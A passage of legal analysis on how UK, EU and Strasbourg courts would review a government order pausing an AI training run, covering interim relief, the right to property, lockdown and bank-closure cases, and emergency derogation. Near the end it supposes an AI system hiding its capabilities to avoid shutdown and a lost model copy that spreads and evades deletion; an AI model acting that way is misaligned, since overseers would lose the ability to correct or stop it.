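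The other main reason for deference is accountability. Voters can remove a government that wrongly leaves a dangerous model running, but they cannot remove a judge who wrongly suspends a halt. However, accountability requires Parliament to know what ministers have done. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether someone in Parliament could scrutinise security directions under clause 43 even when the government had redacted them. The minister said yes, but Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) shows Spencer raising the matter again two weeks later. If ministers keep a direction secret from almost everyone, a judge may be the only outsider who can examine it. A duty to report to Parliament within days, as in Sobel's clause, would strengthen the case for deference.

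Secrecy is a weaker argument for deference than it looks, because the closed procedure exists to let the judge see the evidence. The judge has reason to examine that evidence more carefully when the developer has not seen it, since nobody who built the model has had the chance to point out mistakes.

Judges can therefore reasonably defer to the government's estimate of how likely a cyberattack is, since they have little basis for replacing it. But they are well able to decide for themselves whether ministers looked for a milder measure and treated similar developers alike, and to check whether anyone considered the developer's rights and the loss to users. In *Miss Behavin'* (2007), a case about a sex shop's licence in Belfast, the House of Lords indicated that a court should give more weight to an authority's decision if the authority had carefully considered the rights involved.

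The users' interest may matter more in the UK than ministers expect. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Defenders use the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so stopping a model can remove some protection as well as a danger. A judge could properly expect the government to have considered both effects.

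### Lockdown in England and Scotland

Lockdown cases show how much this kind of scrutiny can vary, even within one country. The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the restrictions the government imposed in England on 26 March 2020. He argued that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 did not allow ministers to lock down a whole population, and that the rules breached Convention rights, including the right to property.

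The Court of Appeal rejected his case in *Dolan* (2020) on 1 December, about eight months after the restrictions had begun. It agreed to consider whether ministers had the power to make the rules, because the answer would matter for later lockdowns, and held that the Act gave them that power. Most of the other arguments no longer mattered in practice, since the government had replaced the rules in July. The judges also thought the human-rights arguments had no real chance of success. They noted that ministers had to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and end any that were no longer necessary.

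A challenge by 27 church leaders in Scotland was more successful. The Scottish government closed places of worship for almost all purposes on 8 January 2021, during a surge in infections, although churches in England could stay open. In *Philip* (2021), Lord Braid, a judge of the Court of Session in Edinburgh, held that the closure disproportionately restricted freedom of religion and was unlawful.

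He accepted that the threat was serious and that ministers had to act quickly. But they had not shown why worship could not continue with limited numbers, distancing and good ventilation, as it had before. They had also given too little weight to what the closure meant to believers, for whom an online service was no real substitute. He emphasised that he was not deciding that every church could safely open.

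The two cases differed in their facts as well as in how generously the courts applied the test. Dolan challenged almost the entire first lockdown, when little was known about the virus. The Scottish churches challenged one rule ten months later, with evidence from earlier services and from England. Courts also protect worship more strongly than business. A developer could cite *Philip* to ask why a safeguard that had worked before would no longer be enough. If it had already run the model for two months on isolated machines without an incident, the government would have to explain what had changed.

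Scottish ministers have no legal power to act against Convention rights, and Scottish courts can strike down Acts of the Scottish Parliament that breach them. But an order from a UK government minister would fall under the Human Rights Act wherever in the UK the data centre was, so the developer would gain little legal advantage by suing in Edinburgh.

The churches won their case 75 days after the closure began, two days before the government had planned to reopen them. By day 75, the developer under the model order would have lost €225 million.

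### Asking for a suspension

As in the EU courts, starting a case does not stop the order, so the developer would have to ask the High Court for interim relief. The court can hear an urgent application within days, or by telephone the same night if necessary. The usual test comes from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried and whether damages would be an adequate remedy for either side. If damages would not be adequate, the judge considers the "balance of convenience", meaning which decision would cause less injustice until the final ruling.

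In *Factortame (No 2)* (1990), Spanish-controlled fishing companies challenged a law that kept their boats off the British register. Lord Goff pointed out that a claimant usually has no right to damages just because a public authority acted unlawfully, so damages will often be an inadequate remedy. The EU courts do not accept that argument, but a British judge could give weight to the developer's €270 million loss even if the developer could survive it.

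But Lord Goff also stressed the public interest in enforcing what appears to be the law. He thought a court should normally suspend a law only if the challenge to it was strong enough to justify such an exceptional step. The fishing companies met this standard by relying on EU law, but Britain has since left the EU. A developer would have the best chance with a clear legal objection, for example that the minister had used a power that covered only released models. An argument that the minister had overestimated the risk would be much weaker at this stage.

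Courts are even less likely to suspend an order when security concerns are involved. In *FTDI Holding* (2025), the High Court refused to suspend an order under the National Security and Investment Act that required the Chinese owner of a Scottish chip company to sell its majority stake. This is discouraging for a developer ordered to pause training, because a pause is easier to reverse than a completed sale.

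The judge would normally also ask the developer to promise compensation if the suspension turned out to be wrong. This protects the other side in a commercial case, but here the government would fear a cyberattack that might cost billions, and a promise from a company that complains about losing €270 million would offer little protection. The developer could instead offer conditions that reduce the danger, such as keeping the model off the internet and letting officials stop the run again without notice.

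The developer might do better to ask for an early final hearing. British courts can combine the decision on whether a claim may proceed with the full hearing, and in an exceptional case they can finish very quickly. After Boris Johnson's government suspended Parliament on 28 August 2019, the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful on 24 September, even though courts in England and Scotland had to hear the cases first. The same 27-day wait under the model order would cost €81 million. That case was about constitutional principle and needed little factual evidence, so a dispute about secret test results would probably take longer. But a developer that could limit its case to the minister's legal powers might get a final ruling with most of the 90 days remaining.

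## Business closures under the Convention right to property

A developer that loses in the national courts and takes its case to Strasbourg would rely mainly on the Convention right to property, Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. The Strasbourg institutions have ruled under it on the closure of a restaurant, several banks, a hotel group and dozens of gyms. Businesses have seldom won by showing that a closure cost them too much, but they have done better when the state gave them no real chance to contest it.

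### Possessions and future income

The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases for the court until the late 1990s, set out the article's three rules in *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Everyone has the right to enjoy their possessions peacefully. A state may deprive someone of a possession only in the public interest and as the law provides. It may also, in the general interest, control how people use their property.

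The court therefore asks whether the applicant had a possession, and whether the state took it or only controlled its use. The measure must then have a proper basis in law, serve the general interest and strike a fair balance between that interest and the applicant's rights. The balance is not fair if the applicant had to bear an "individual and excessive burden".

*Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989) concerned a restaurant in Helsingborg called Le Cardinal. Tax inspectors had found errors in the records of its alcohol sales from 1980, when another company with the same owner ran it. A criminal court acquitted the owner in May 1983, but in July the county authority revoked the restaurant's alcohol licence with immediate effect. Tre Traktörer, which now ran the restaurant, said the restaurant had to close the next day. The company asked for a delay until the following March to give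 its staff notice, but a higher authority refused.

The Swedish government argued that an alcohol licence was not a possession. The court held that the economic interests connected with running the restaurant were possessions. The business depended on the licence, and losing it had reduced the restaurant's value and its goodwill, which is roughly what a buyer would pay for an established clientele and reputation.

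Income that a business only expects to earn is not a possession protected by the right to property. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v UK* (2000), a firearms wholesaler complained about the handgun ban that followed the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, and calculated its lost goodwill from the profits it had expected to make. The court held that this was in substance a claim for future income, which becomes a possession only when a business has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

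This distinction is hard to apply, since buyers pay for a clientele because they expect it to bring in money. In *Pinnacle*, the accountants valued the company of that name at £1.3 million, based on expected earnings of £220,000 a year, but its net assets were worth only £128,665. About nine-tenths of the claimed value therefore depended on future profits.

### What an AI developer could claim

Chips that a developer owns are clearly possessions, and a contract to rent computing power can give it rights that the article protects. The court does not appear to have ruled on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. But in *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007), its Grand Chamber held that even an application to register a trade mark could be a possession, because it had economic value. Weights that cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce, and that competitors would pay for,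 should qualify too.

Money that customers already owe under a contract is also a possession, but the hope that they will renew is not. In an unfinished training run, the latest saved version of the model is a possession because it is an existing asset, but the profit from the finished model is future income and therefore is not. A model that nobody has used yet also has no clientele. An order that switched off a chatbot with millions of subscribers would therefore affect more of the developer's possessions than the model order would.

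Suppose €1 million of the developer's daily loss under the model order is rent, wages and other costs that continue during the halt, and €2 million is expected profit. Over 90 days, the expected profit would total €180 million, which would probably fall outside the right to property. The developer could still use the €90 million in continuing costs to show how heavily the order had affected its existing business.

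### Taking property or controlling its use

If a state takes property, it normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. If it only controls how the owner uses the property, the lack of compensation is one factor among several. Businesses therefore often argue that a closure amounted to expropriation, but they usually fail. In Tre Traktörer's case, the court found that the state had only controlled the use of property, because the company still had its lease and the restaurant's contents.

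In *Prodisotel S.A.U. and Others v. Spain* (2025), forty applicants from the Meliá hotel group complained about Spain's closure of hotels in spring 2020, after unsuccessfully claiming €118 million from the state. The court treated the closure as a control of use, not an expropriation, because the applicants still owned their hotels, could have sold them and could reopen from 11 May. In *Forai v. Slovakia* (2026), it also treated a freeze of a criminal suspect's bank accounts and shares as a control of use, although the period it examined lasted almost 22 months.

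The model order would almost certainly be a control of use as well, since the developer would keep its chips and weights and could resume training after 90 days. An order to delete the weights would look more like expropriation, but it might still count as a control of use. In *Handyside v UK* (1976), the British authorities had destroyed copies of a schoolbook that a court considered obscene. The Strasbourg court treated the destruction as a control of use because states may destroy items that a court has lawfully found to be illicit and dangerous.

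### The cattle-head firms that lost everything but their equipment

The nine applicants in *Pinnacle* were small businesses that removed meat from cattle heads for use in burgers, sausages and similar products. In March 1996 scientific advisers to the British government reported new findings on BSE, or mad cow disease, and recommended treating almost the whole head as unfit for food. On 29 March a new order made it a crime to sell any part of the head for people or animals to eat. The applicants had broken no rules, and several had recently spent heavily on their premises to meet hygiene standards. Six of the nine stopped trading entirely.

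They accepted the ban but argued that the government should have compensated them for losing their livelihood. The government had paid them 65% of the pre-crisis value of the stock they could no longer sell, but nothing for the loss of their businesses. Six of them received a total of over £430,000 for their stock.

The European Commission of Human Rights rejected their complaint without a full hearing. It accepted that the ban had affected their businesses, but thought the accountants had exaggerated the loss, because fear of BSE would have depressed the market for head meat anyway. The applicants also still owned their vehicles, premises and equipment, and could sell them or use at least some of them for other meat. Given these facts and the aim of protecting the public from a potentially fatal disease whose extent nobody knew, the Commission found that the burden was not excessive.

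The applicants also complained of discrimination, because farmers, slaughterhouses and renderers, which process animal waste, had received far more aid. The government said those businesses were essential links in the beef supply chain and the applicants were not. The Commission considered this distinction reasonable, since nobody had a right to compensation.

This decision is discouraging for an AI developer, because a data centre has many more alternative uses than a plant for processing cattle heads, and a 90-day pause is far milder than a permanent ban. But the government had acted against a whole trade, so the applicants could not object that it had singled them out and spared a competitor. An AI developer could raise that objection, as Bank Mellat did in the UK.

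### Why Capital Bank won

*Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005) began during Bulgaria's banking crisis. On 27 March 1997 the central bank found Capital Bank insolvent, and in May it stopped the bank from taking deposits or making loans. Two shareholders tried to rescue the bank by buying some of its debts at a discount and exchanging them for new shares. The central bank did not accept that this improved the bank's finances enough, and on 20 November it revoked the licence. The decision took effect immediately, and no court could review it.

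Capital Bank said it had paid the debt the central bank had mentioned and had money in American accounts. The Sofia City Court refused to consider this evidence. It read a new banking law as requiring it to check only that the central bank had revoked the licence and submitted a copy of the decision. The court ordered the bank's liquidation on 6 January 1998, 47 days after the revocation.

Capital Bank did not control its own defence. Administrators appointed by the central bank represented it at the hearing, and liquidators later replaced them. The liquidators did not appeal, and when the public prosecutor did, citing an expert report that the bank's assets covered its liabilities, they joined the central bank in opposing the appeal. Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation upheld the liquidation, and five of its judges confirmed that courts could not reconsider whether the bank was insolvent.

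The Strasbourg court found that Bulgaria had violated Capital Bank's right to a fair trial, under Article 6 of the Convention, and its right to property. The Bulgarian courts had treated the central bank's finding as binding and so had not decided the most important question in the case. On property, the Strasbourg court accepted that a central bank may have to act without warning if a delay could harm depositors or the financial system. But here the central bank had known about the problems for almost eight months and could have heard Capital Bank before revoking its licence. Even in a real emergency, Capital Bank should have been able to challenge the decision afterwards. Without such safeguards against arbitrary action, the revocation was not lawful under the Convention, so the court did not need to weigh its benefits against its harms.

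The Court found similar violations in *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria* (2022), which concerned another Bulgarian bank closure. These cases suggest that an authority halting an AI model should first tell the developer what it has found and listen to the reply, if it can wait a few days without serious danger. If it cannot wait, a court should examine the order soon afterwards and be able to question the facts. A law would repeat the mistakes in *Capital Bank* if it made judges accept a safety institute's finding that a model was dangerous, or if it let an official administrator take over the company and decide whether to appeal.

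The company Tre Traktörer lost its property claim because the European Court of Human Rights gave Sweden wide latitude in alcohol policy, but it won under Article 6 because no Swedish court could review the revocation of its alcohol licence.

None of the successful applicants received much money. The court rejected Tre Traktörer's and Capital Bank's claims for financial losses, though it awarded some legal costs. In the 2022 case, it called for new judicial review proceedings instead of damages, and added that these need not reverse the closure, since a fair procedure might have led to the same decision.

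### Using the national courts first

The duty to exhaust national remedies applies even in a crisis. In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale v Switzerland* (2023), a trade-union association in Geneva complained that a Covid ban on public gatherings had prevented its May Day demonstration in 2020. A seven-judge chamber found a violation of freedom of assembly, but the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible because the association had not exhausted Swiss remedies. It could have sought an exception to the ban and challenged a refusal, and the Swiss courts could then have considered whether the ban was constitutional. The Grand Chamber thought it especially important to use national remedies first in an unprecedented emergency, when national authorities have to balance many competing interests.

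A Slovenian fireworks seller made a similar mistake. Slovenia banned the sale of fireworks to consumers from 21 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, when the company would have expected good sales. The company waited until the following December to ask the constitutional court to review the ban, and sued for damages only after it had applied to Strasbourg. In *Piro Planet D.O.O. v. Slovenia* (2025), the Strasbourg court held that the property complaint was premature while the damages case continued. It added that the company could have asked for a temporary suspension as soon as the ban took effect.

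A developer should therefore apply for a suspension immediately, even if it expects to lose, and rely on its right to property from the start. If national law allows a claim for damages with some prospect of success, the developer should normally pursue that claim too before going to Strasbourg.

### Gyms, bookshops and a ski lift

In *Toromag, S.R.O. against Slovakia* (2022), its first case on lockdown closures in Slovakia, the Strasbourg court rejected applications from five gym owners as an abuse of the right to apply, without deciding whether the closures had violated their right to property. The owners had complained that the public-health authority closed their gyms in spring 2020 without the power to do so. They told the court that they could not challenge the closures before Slovakia's constitutional court, but did not mention that they had complaints pending there. Four of them also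 failed to disclose that they had received state aid.

The same lawyer represented the applicants in *Scheffer and Others v. Slovakia* (2025), 48 applications about later closures. The court rejected 21 of them because the applicants had again concealed state aid, and struck out two others. It considered the merits of the remaining 25 and found, by a majority, that none showed a violation. The court's registry keeps a list, *Article 1 of Protocol No. 1*, of the rulings it has selected for updating its guide to the right to property. Of those from November 2023 to October 2026, only *Scheffer* is about lockdown closures.

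Imrich Scheffer's gym was closed for 130 days and operated under restrictions for another 33. The court accepted that the closures had a legal basis, because parliament had clarified the health authority's powers in October 2020. It gave Slovakia wide latitude in public health, and would have disagreed with its view of the public interest only if that view had been "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The applicants argued only in general terms that milder measures could have worked, and the court did not make the government prove otherwise.

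The judges were equally sceptical about the claimed losses. The pandemic would have kept some customers away even if the gyms had stayed open, and a business could make up for a bad period later. The court also doubted that the applicants could claim both their running costs and the revenue that those costs would have helped them earn. State aid had reduced many of the losses, and some applicants had not explained why they did not ask for any.

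In May 2026 the court followed this reasoning in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2026). A ski-lift operator had received about €30,000 in aid against an estimated €178,466 in lost income. A company with 68 bookshops and 15 cafés had received about €2.2 million against an estimated €3.5 million in lost profits for 2021. The court called the aid to both companies "substantial". That description is fair for the bookseller, but the ski-lift operator had recovered only about a sixth of its estimated loss.

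The bookseller also complained that newsstands and hardware stores could stay open. The court replied that they were not comparable businesses, but it did not examine the shops and their customers as closely as the Munich judges had in 2020.

### Would the model order violate the right to property?

The lockdown rulings are less useful to a government that halts one training run. The closures in *Prodisotel* and *Scheffer* applied to whole sectors, and most of Europe had similar ones, which counted in the states' favour. Neither would be true of an order against one developer. The developer could also prove the cause of its loss more easily than a gym owner could, because only the order would be stopping the run. The authority could still argue that the developer would recover some of the loss by releasing the model later.

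The gym owners also lost even though they could not challenge the closures directly in court. The judges accepted this because the closures were general legislation, and the Convention does not guarantee a remedy against a country's laws. They also noted that the owners could go to court over their claims for aid. A government might try to rely on this reasoning by prohibiting all training runs above a certain size instead of naming a company. If only one run in the country was that large, the developer would argue that the rule was in effect an individual order. The developer should explain exactly how the rule affected it, because the gym owners had challenged only the closures' existence and general terms.

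If the authority had a clear statutory power, gave reasons and let a court review the evidence within a few weeks, the developer would probably lose. The order would serve public safety, last only 90 days and leave the developer with its chips and model weights. The European Court of Human Rights would be unlikely to decide for itself whether the danger justified a €270 million loss.

The developer's chances would be much better if it received a letter with no specific reasons and the national courts accepted the government's word. It could also win if the statute covered only released models. If the state had suspended part of its Convention obligations through a derogation, the developer would also have to challenge the derogation.

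### How long a ruling takes

The table shows how long these cases took in Strasbourg, not counting the time that the applicants had already spent in their national courts.

| Applicant | Application | Ruling | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tre Traktörer | January 1984 | July 1989 | 5.5 | Lost on property, won on access to a court |
| Pinnacle and others | September 1996 | October 1998 | 2.1 | Lost |
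| Capital Bank | December 1998 | November 2005 | 6.9 | Won |
| Korporativna Targovska Banka | September 2015 | August 2022 | 7.0 | Won |
| Toromag and others | September 2020 | June 2022 | 1.8 | Rejected as abusive |
| Scheffer and others | March 2021 | December 2025 | 4.7 | Lost |
| Denim Retail and others | April 2021 | May 2026 | 5.0 | Lost |
| Piro Planet | July 2022 | April 2025 | 2.7 | Premature |
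| Meliá hotels | August 2024 | July 2025 | 0.9 | Lost |

The quickest rulings all went against the applicants. The court dismissed the Meliá case without asking the Spanish government to respond, according to the Spanish government's *Recopilación de decisiones y sentencias del Tribunal Europeo de Derechos Humanos*. A developer with a serious case should expect to wait about five to seven years, possibly longer. Another Bulgarian bank applied in February 2005 and waited over eleven years for its judgment (European Court of Human Rights, 2016). The Meliá companies had spent three years seeking compensation in Spain before applying. If the developer did the same, its ruling would come eight to ten years after a 90-day halt.

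The European Court of Human Rights can ask a state to suspend a measure while a case is pending, but it rarely does so unless someone's life or physical safety is at risk. In October 2004 Capital Bank asked it to stop the sale of the bank's business. The court refused within a week, and three months later a competitor, Central Cooperative Bank, agreed to buy the business for one lev plus about 3.3 million leva for its creditors.

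A start-up might not survive until the judgment. Toromag ceased to exist in August 2022, and the court struck out its second application because nobody else asked to continue it. Capital Bank had also ceased to exist by the time it won, but its former chairman and vice-chairman had brought the case on its behalf. Central Cooperative Bank tried to withdraw the application, but the court refused. If the founders of a halted developer sell the company, the buyer may have no interest in suing the government.

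## Derogation from the Convention in an emergency

A government that expected to lose a property case in Strasbourg could try to suspend the right to property temporarily. Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend, or "derogate from", some of its obligations in wartime or during another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". States have derogated because of terrorism, a coup attempt and the Covid-19 pandemic, but none appears to have done so because of AI.

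### What Article 15 requires

Even in a genuine emergency, a measure may go no further than the situation strictly requires, and it must not conflict with the state's other obligations under international law. The state must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, which drew up the Convention, what measures it has taken and why, and must report when they end. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that notification makes the derogation public and informs the other member states, which enforce the Convention collectively.

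Turkey broke the condition that measures taken under a derogation be consistent with international law when it detained Aydın Sefa Akay, a judge at a United Nations tribunal, after the coup attempt of July 2016. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* (2026), the detention was inconsistent with Turkey's duty to respect diplomatic immunity. An EU member state could face a similar objection if it used a derogation to disregard EU law, since the EU treaties are also international obligations.

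A state can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery, or punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it. It also cannot suspend the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The right to property has no such protection, so a government could derogate from a developer's property rights, but it could not prosecute the developer for a training run that was legal at the time.

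The Strasbourg court first asks whether the measure complies with the Convention without the derogation. It considers the derogation only if the measure would otherwise breach the Convention.

### When a danger becomes an emergency

The court defined an emergency in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), a case about a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained for five months without trial. An emergency must be an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". Ireland met this test because an armed group was operating on its territory and attacking targets across the border, and the ordinary courts could not cope.

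In the Greek case (1969), the European Commission of Human Rights added that the emergency must be actual or imminent, and that the restrictions the Convention normally allows must be plainly inadequate. Army officers had seized power in Greece in April 1967 and justified their derogation partly by the danger of a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained, and the Commission examined the evidence and found no emergency that justified the derogation.

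In *Dareskizb Ltd v Armenia* (2021), a newspaper publisher successfully challenged a derogation. The authorities had stopped it from printing its newspaper during a state of emergency in 2008, after protests over an election. The court held that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation, despite their size and the violence they might have involved. It therefore did not need to consider whether stopping the newspaper was necessary.

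Governments usually succeed in showing that an emergency exists, although Greece and Armenia did not. The court gives them a wide margin of appreciation because they are closer to events. It has accepted emergencies that affected only one region, such as Northern Ireland or south-eastern Turkey, and some that lasted for many years. A government must show more to justify the measures it took than to establish that there was an emergency.

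### Accepting the emergency and rejecting the measure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK derogated from the right to liberty so that it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. It was the only Convention state to derogate because of al-Qaeda. In *A v Home Secretary* (2004), eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency, some with doubts. Lord Hoffmann disagreed because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

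The government still lost by eight votes to one. It had left British suspects free although some posed a similar threat, and it let foreign detainees go if they agreed to leave the country, even though they could have continued to plot from abroad. The judges concluded that detention was not strictly required and that it discriminated against foreigners. In *A and Others v UK* (2009), the Strasbourg court agreed with them that there was an emergency and that the measure was not strictly required. It said it would depart from a national supreme court's finding that a measure was not strictly required only if that court had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion.

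The same two objections could defeat the model order if the government let a competitor continue an equally dangerous run or let the developer move its own run abroad.

Turkey's derogation after the coup attempt led to a similar result. Mehmet Hasan Altan, an economics professor and journalist, spent more than a year in detention on suspicion of links to the plotters, largely because of what he had written and said on television. Turkey's constitutional court found the detention unlawful in January 2018, but lower courts refused to release him. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v Turkey* (2018), the Strasbourg court accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency, but held that his detention was not strictly required. It added that an emergency must not become a pretext for limiting political debate.

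Another Turkish case would help a developer more. In *Pişkin v Turkey* (2020), a public employee had lost his job under an emergency decree. The European Court of Human Rights was prepared to accept a simplified dismissal procedure after a coup attempt. But the Turkish courts had failed to examine his arguments properly, even though the decree had not limited what they could review, and the derogation did not excuse this. A derogation would probably not excuse judges who simply accepted a minister's word that a model was dangerous.

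A derogation also covers only what a government does under it. In several Turkish cases, the authorities had detained people under an ordinary law that required evidence to support the suspicion against them. That law had not changed during the emergency. The European Court of Human Rights held that detention without such evidence broke the law, so the derogation was irrelevant. A government that derogated and then halted a model under an unchanged product-safety statute would still have to meet that statute's conditions.

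### The pandemic derogations

By 20 March 2020, Latvia, Romania, Moldova, Armenia and Estonia had invoked Article 15, according to Agence Europe (2020). Albania, Georgia, North Macedonia, San Marino and Serbia followed, bringing the total to ten of the Convention's 47 members at the time. Most of these first derogations lasted a few months. Georgia kept renewing its derogation and was the last country to update the Council of Europe's *Derogations Covid-19* (2023), which is current to 2 January 2023.

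Most states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the UK, imposed their lockdowns without derogating. So did Portugal, Bulgaria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, although they declared states of emergency at home. They did not obviously need to derogate, because the Convention already lets states restrict movement, gatherings, worship and property to protect public health. The Slovak government later successfully defended its gym closures in Strasbourg on that basis.

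Scholars disagreed about whether this restraint was good for human rights. Alan Greene (2020) argued that states should derogate, since the pandemic was close to an ideal case for Article 15. He warned that exceptional powers used under the ordinary rules might come to seem normal. Martin Scheinin, a former United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued that governments should rely on the ordinary limits on rights wherever these were sufficient. The blog Strasbourg Observers (2022) polled its readers in early April 2020, and the vote was close.

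Scheinin's side can point out that emergency powers tend to spread to other uses. After the 2015 terrorist attacks, France used its emergency legislation to confine activists it suspected of planning violence at a climate summit. But recent migration rulings give Greene some support. Belarus had steered migrants to the borders of Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to pressure the EU, and on 24 November 2026 the Strasbourg court decided three cases about people those countries had sent back. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Urteil* (2026), the court spoke of a "new reality" and held that sending people back in this situation does not in itself violate the ban on ill-treatment. The authorities have to identify only people who are evidently vulnerable or have a specific basis for claiming an evident, immediate danger.

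European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments* calls this a "de facto derogation" from a right that no state may suspend. The criticism is persuasive because the court changed the content of the right, and the change has no end date. If judges can relax even this right for a new kind of threat, a government worried about AI may see little reason to derogate from a much weaker right such as property.

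The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on the validity of any pandemic derogation. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), a member of the European Parliament complained about a 52-day lockdown. Romania had derogated from freedom of movement, but he relied only on the right to liberty, which the court held did not apply. As the court's *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024) recounts, he had not explained how the lockdown affected him personally. In a later case about a Romanian prisoner who wanted to attend church, the derogation had already lapsed when the prison refused him, according to the legal database Lexploria.

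The court had a better opportunity to rule on a derogation in *Pešić and Others v. Serbia* (2026). From March to May 2020, Serbia confined older people to their homes more strictly than everyone else, at first for three whole days and later with set times for going out. Its notice of derogation to the Council of Europe did not say which rights it was suspending. The court found the restrictions proportionate under the ordinary rules because the government had reviewed them regularly and eased them as the danger fell, so it did not consider whether the derogation was valid.

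The court may yet have to decide in *Chirilă*, a Romanian case about a two-month ban on collective worship. The ECLJ, a Christian advocacy group that intervened, argues that Romania struggled to show why milder measures would not have worked. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Would an AI emergency qualify?

If an AI system had shut down hospitals and power stations across a country, the government could almost certainly derogate, because the emergency would already exist and would affect the whole population. An attack confined to one region might also be enough. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have been enough, because it compromised one company's systems and did not disrupt the organised life of any country.

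Even after a national attack, the government would have to connect the emergency to the order. Switching off the attacking system would be easy to justify, but the model order suspends a training run, which would not stop a different system that is already running. The government would therefore need evidence linking the run to the attack, for example that the run was producing the next version of the attacking system, or that the attacker was using the developer's computers.

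A forecast of loss of control, in which people could no longer stop or correct an AI system, is much harder to fit into Article 15. A government relying on one would find its best authority in *A and Others v UK*. The detainees argued that no attack was imminent, and the court replied that a state does not have to wait for disaster before it acts. It judged the threat mainly on what the UK government knew in 2001, though it also considered the London bombings of July 2005.

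The government could add that loss of control might be irreversible. An advanced system might hide its capabilities until nobody could shut it down, so the last chance to act could come long before any visible harm. This argument is serious, because the imminence requirement is meant to stop governments from acting before they need to, and it makes little sense to apply it so strictly that they must wait until it is too late.

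But in 2001 the British government could point to an organisation that had just killed almost 3,000 people and wanted to kill more. A government relying on a forecast about a model that does not exist yet would have no comparable evidence, and experts disagree about whether such a model would resist control. A danger with no expected date could also justify a derogation for decades. The court has tolerated long emergencies, but in those cases people were being killed or a known group was planning attacks.

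Suppose the government's experts estimate a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the next ten years, spread evenly. The chance that it happens during the 90 days of the model order is then about 0.25%, which few judges would call imminent. But if the catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, eliminating that 0.25% chance is worth €2.5 billion, more than nine times the developer's loss of €270 million. An order that eliminated the risk for those 90 days could therefore be proportionate under the ordinary right to property, even if there were no emergency under Article 15.

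The judges would probably answer differently if the evidence concerned a particular system. Suppose the developer had lost track of a copy of its model, and tests showed that the model could spread between computers and evade deletion. Nobody would have been hurt yet, but the government could say what it expected to happen and why it might happen within days. That danger would be much closer to the terrorist threat of 2001 than to the takeover that the Greek officers claimed to fear.

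### What a derogation would add

A derogation would make little difference to the model order, because a state can already control the use of property in the general interest. It might matter more if the government seized a data centre or deleted a model's weights without paying compensation. The developer would have a stronger argument that it bore an excessive burden, and the government might need to rely on Article 15 to answer that argument.

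A derogation could also help a government that had skipped some procedural safeguards. The court accepts that a state fighting an emergency cannot provide every safeguard from the first day, so a derogation from the right to a fair trial might excuse a hearing held some weeks late. In *Baş v Turkey* (2020), however, the court applied Article 15 more strictly as the emergency became less intense. A delay acceptable in the first week of an AI attack might not be in the tenth, when the model order would still have almost four weeks left.

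Derogating has political drawbacks. The government would have to give reasons it might prefer to keep secret and announce that AI threatened the life of the nation, which could alarm the public and the markets. It could reduce the embarrassment by saying only that its measures "may" involve a derogation, as states commonly do. The court does not treat such a notice as an admission that the measures breach the Convention.

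National courts could still hear challenges after a derogation. In the UK, a derogation takes effect under the Human Rights Act only if ministers make an order. The order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and courts can quash it, as the House of Lords did in *A v Home Secretary*. In Germany, the developer could still rely on any rights it had under the national constitution, because Article 15 does not affect them.

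### EU law has no equivalent clause

The Charter has no equivalent of Article 15, so the Commission could not suspend a developer's Charter rights even during an AI attack. It would have to rely on Article 52(1), which allows restrictions at any time if they have a basis in law, are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. The General Court upheld the wartime ban on RT France under these conditions, so they leave considerable room for emergency measures. The Commission would need a derogation clause only to go beyond what Article 52(1) allows, for instance to close a developer down completely and permanently without respecting the essence of its freedom to do business.

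Member states have somewhat more freedom. The official explanations to the Charter say that it does not affect their ability to use Article 15 of the Convention for national defence in wartime or to maintain law and order. They refer to Article 347 TFEU, which covers national measures that disrupt the EU's internal market. A state may have to take such measures because of serious internal disturbances affecting law and order, war, serious international tension that amounts to a threat of war, or obligations it has accepted to maintain peace and international security. It must consult the other member states about limiting the disruption.

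Article 347 could matter if a national halt conflicted with the AI Act, for example because only the Commission had the power to restrict the model. But *Johnston* (1986) limits its use. The case concerned a Northern Ireland police force that refused to let women carry guns, and the Court of Justice held that such treaty exceptions cover exceptional and clearly defined situations and do not exempt every security measure from EU law. The Commission or another member state can go directly to the Court under Article 348 if it thinks a government is misusing Article 347, and the Court rules in private.

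Judges might still hesitate to intervene quickly. In February 1994 Greece imposed a trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia, relying on the provision that later became Article 347. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to suspend the embargo, but the Court refused in June. Greece lifted the embargo the following year, and the case ended without a judgment.

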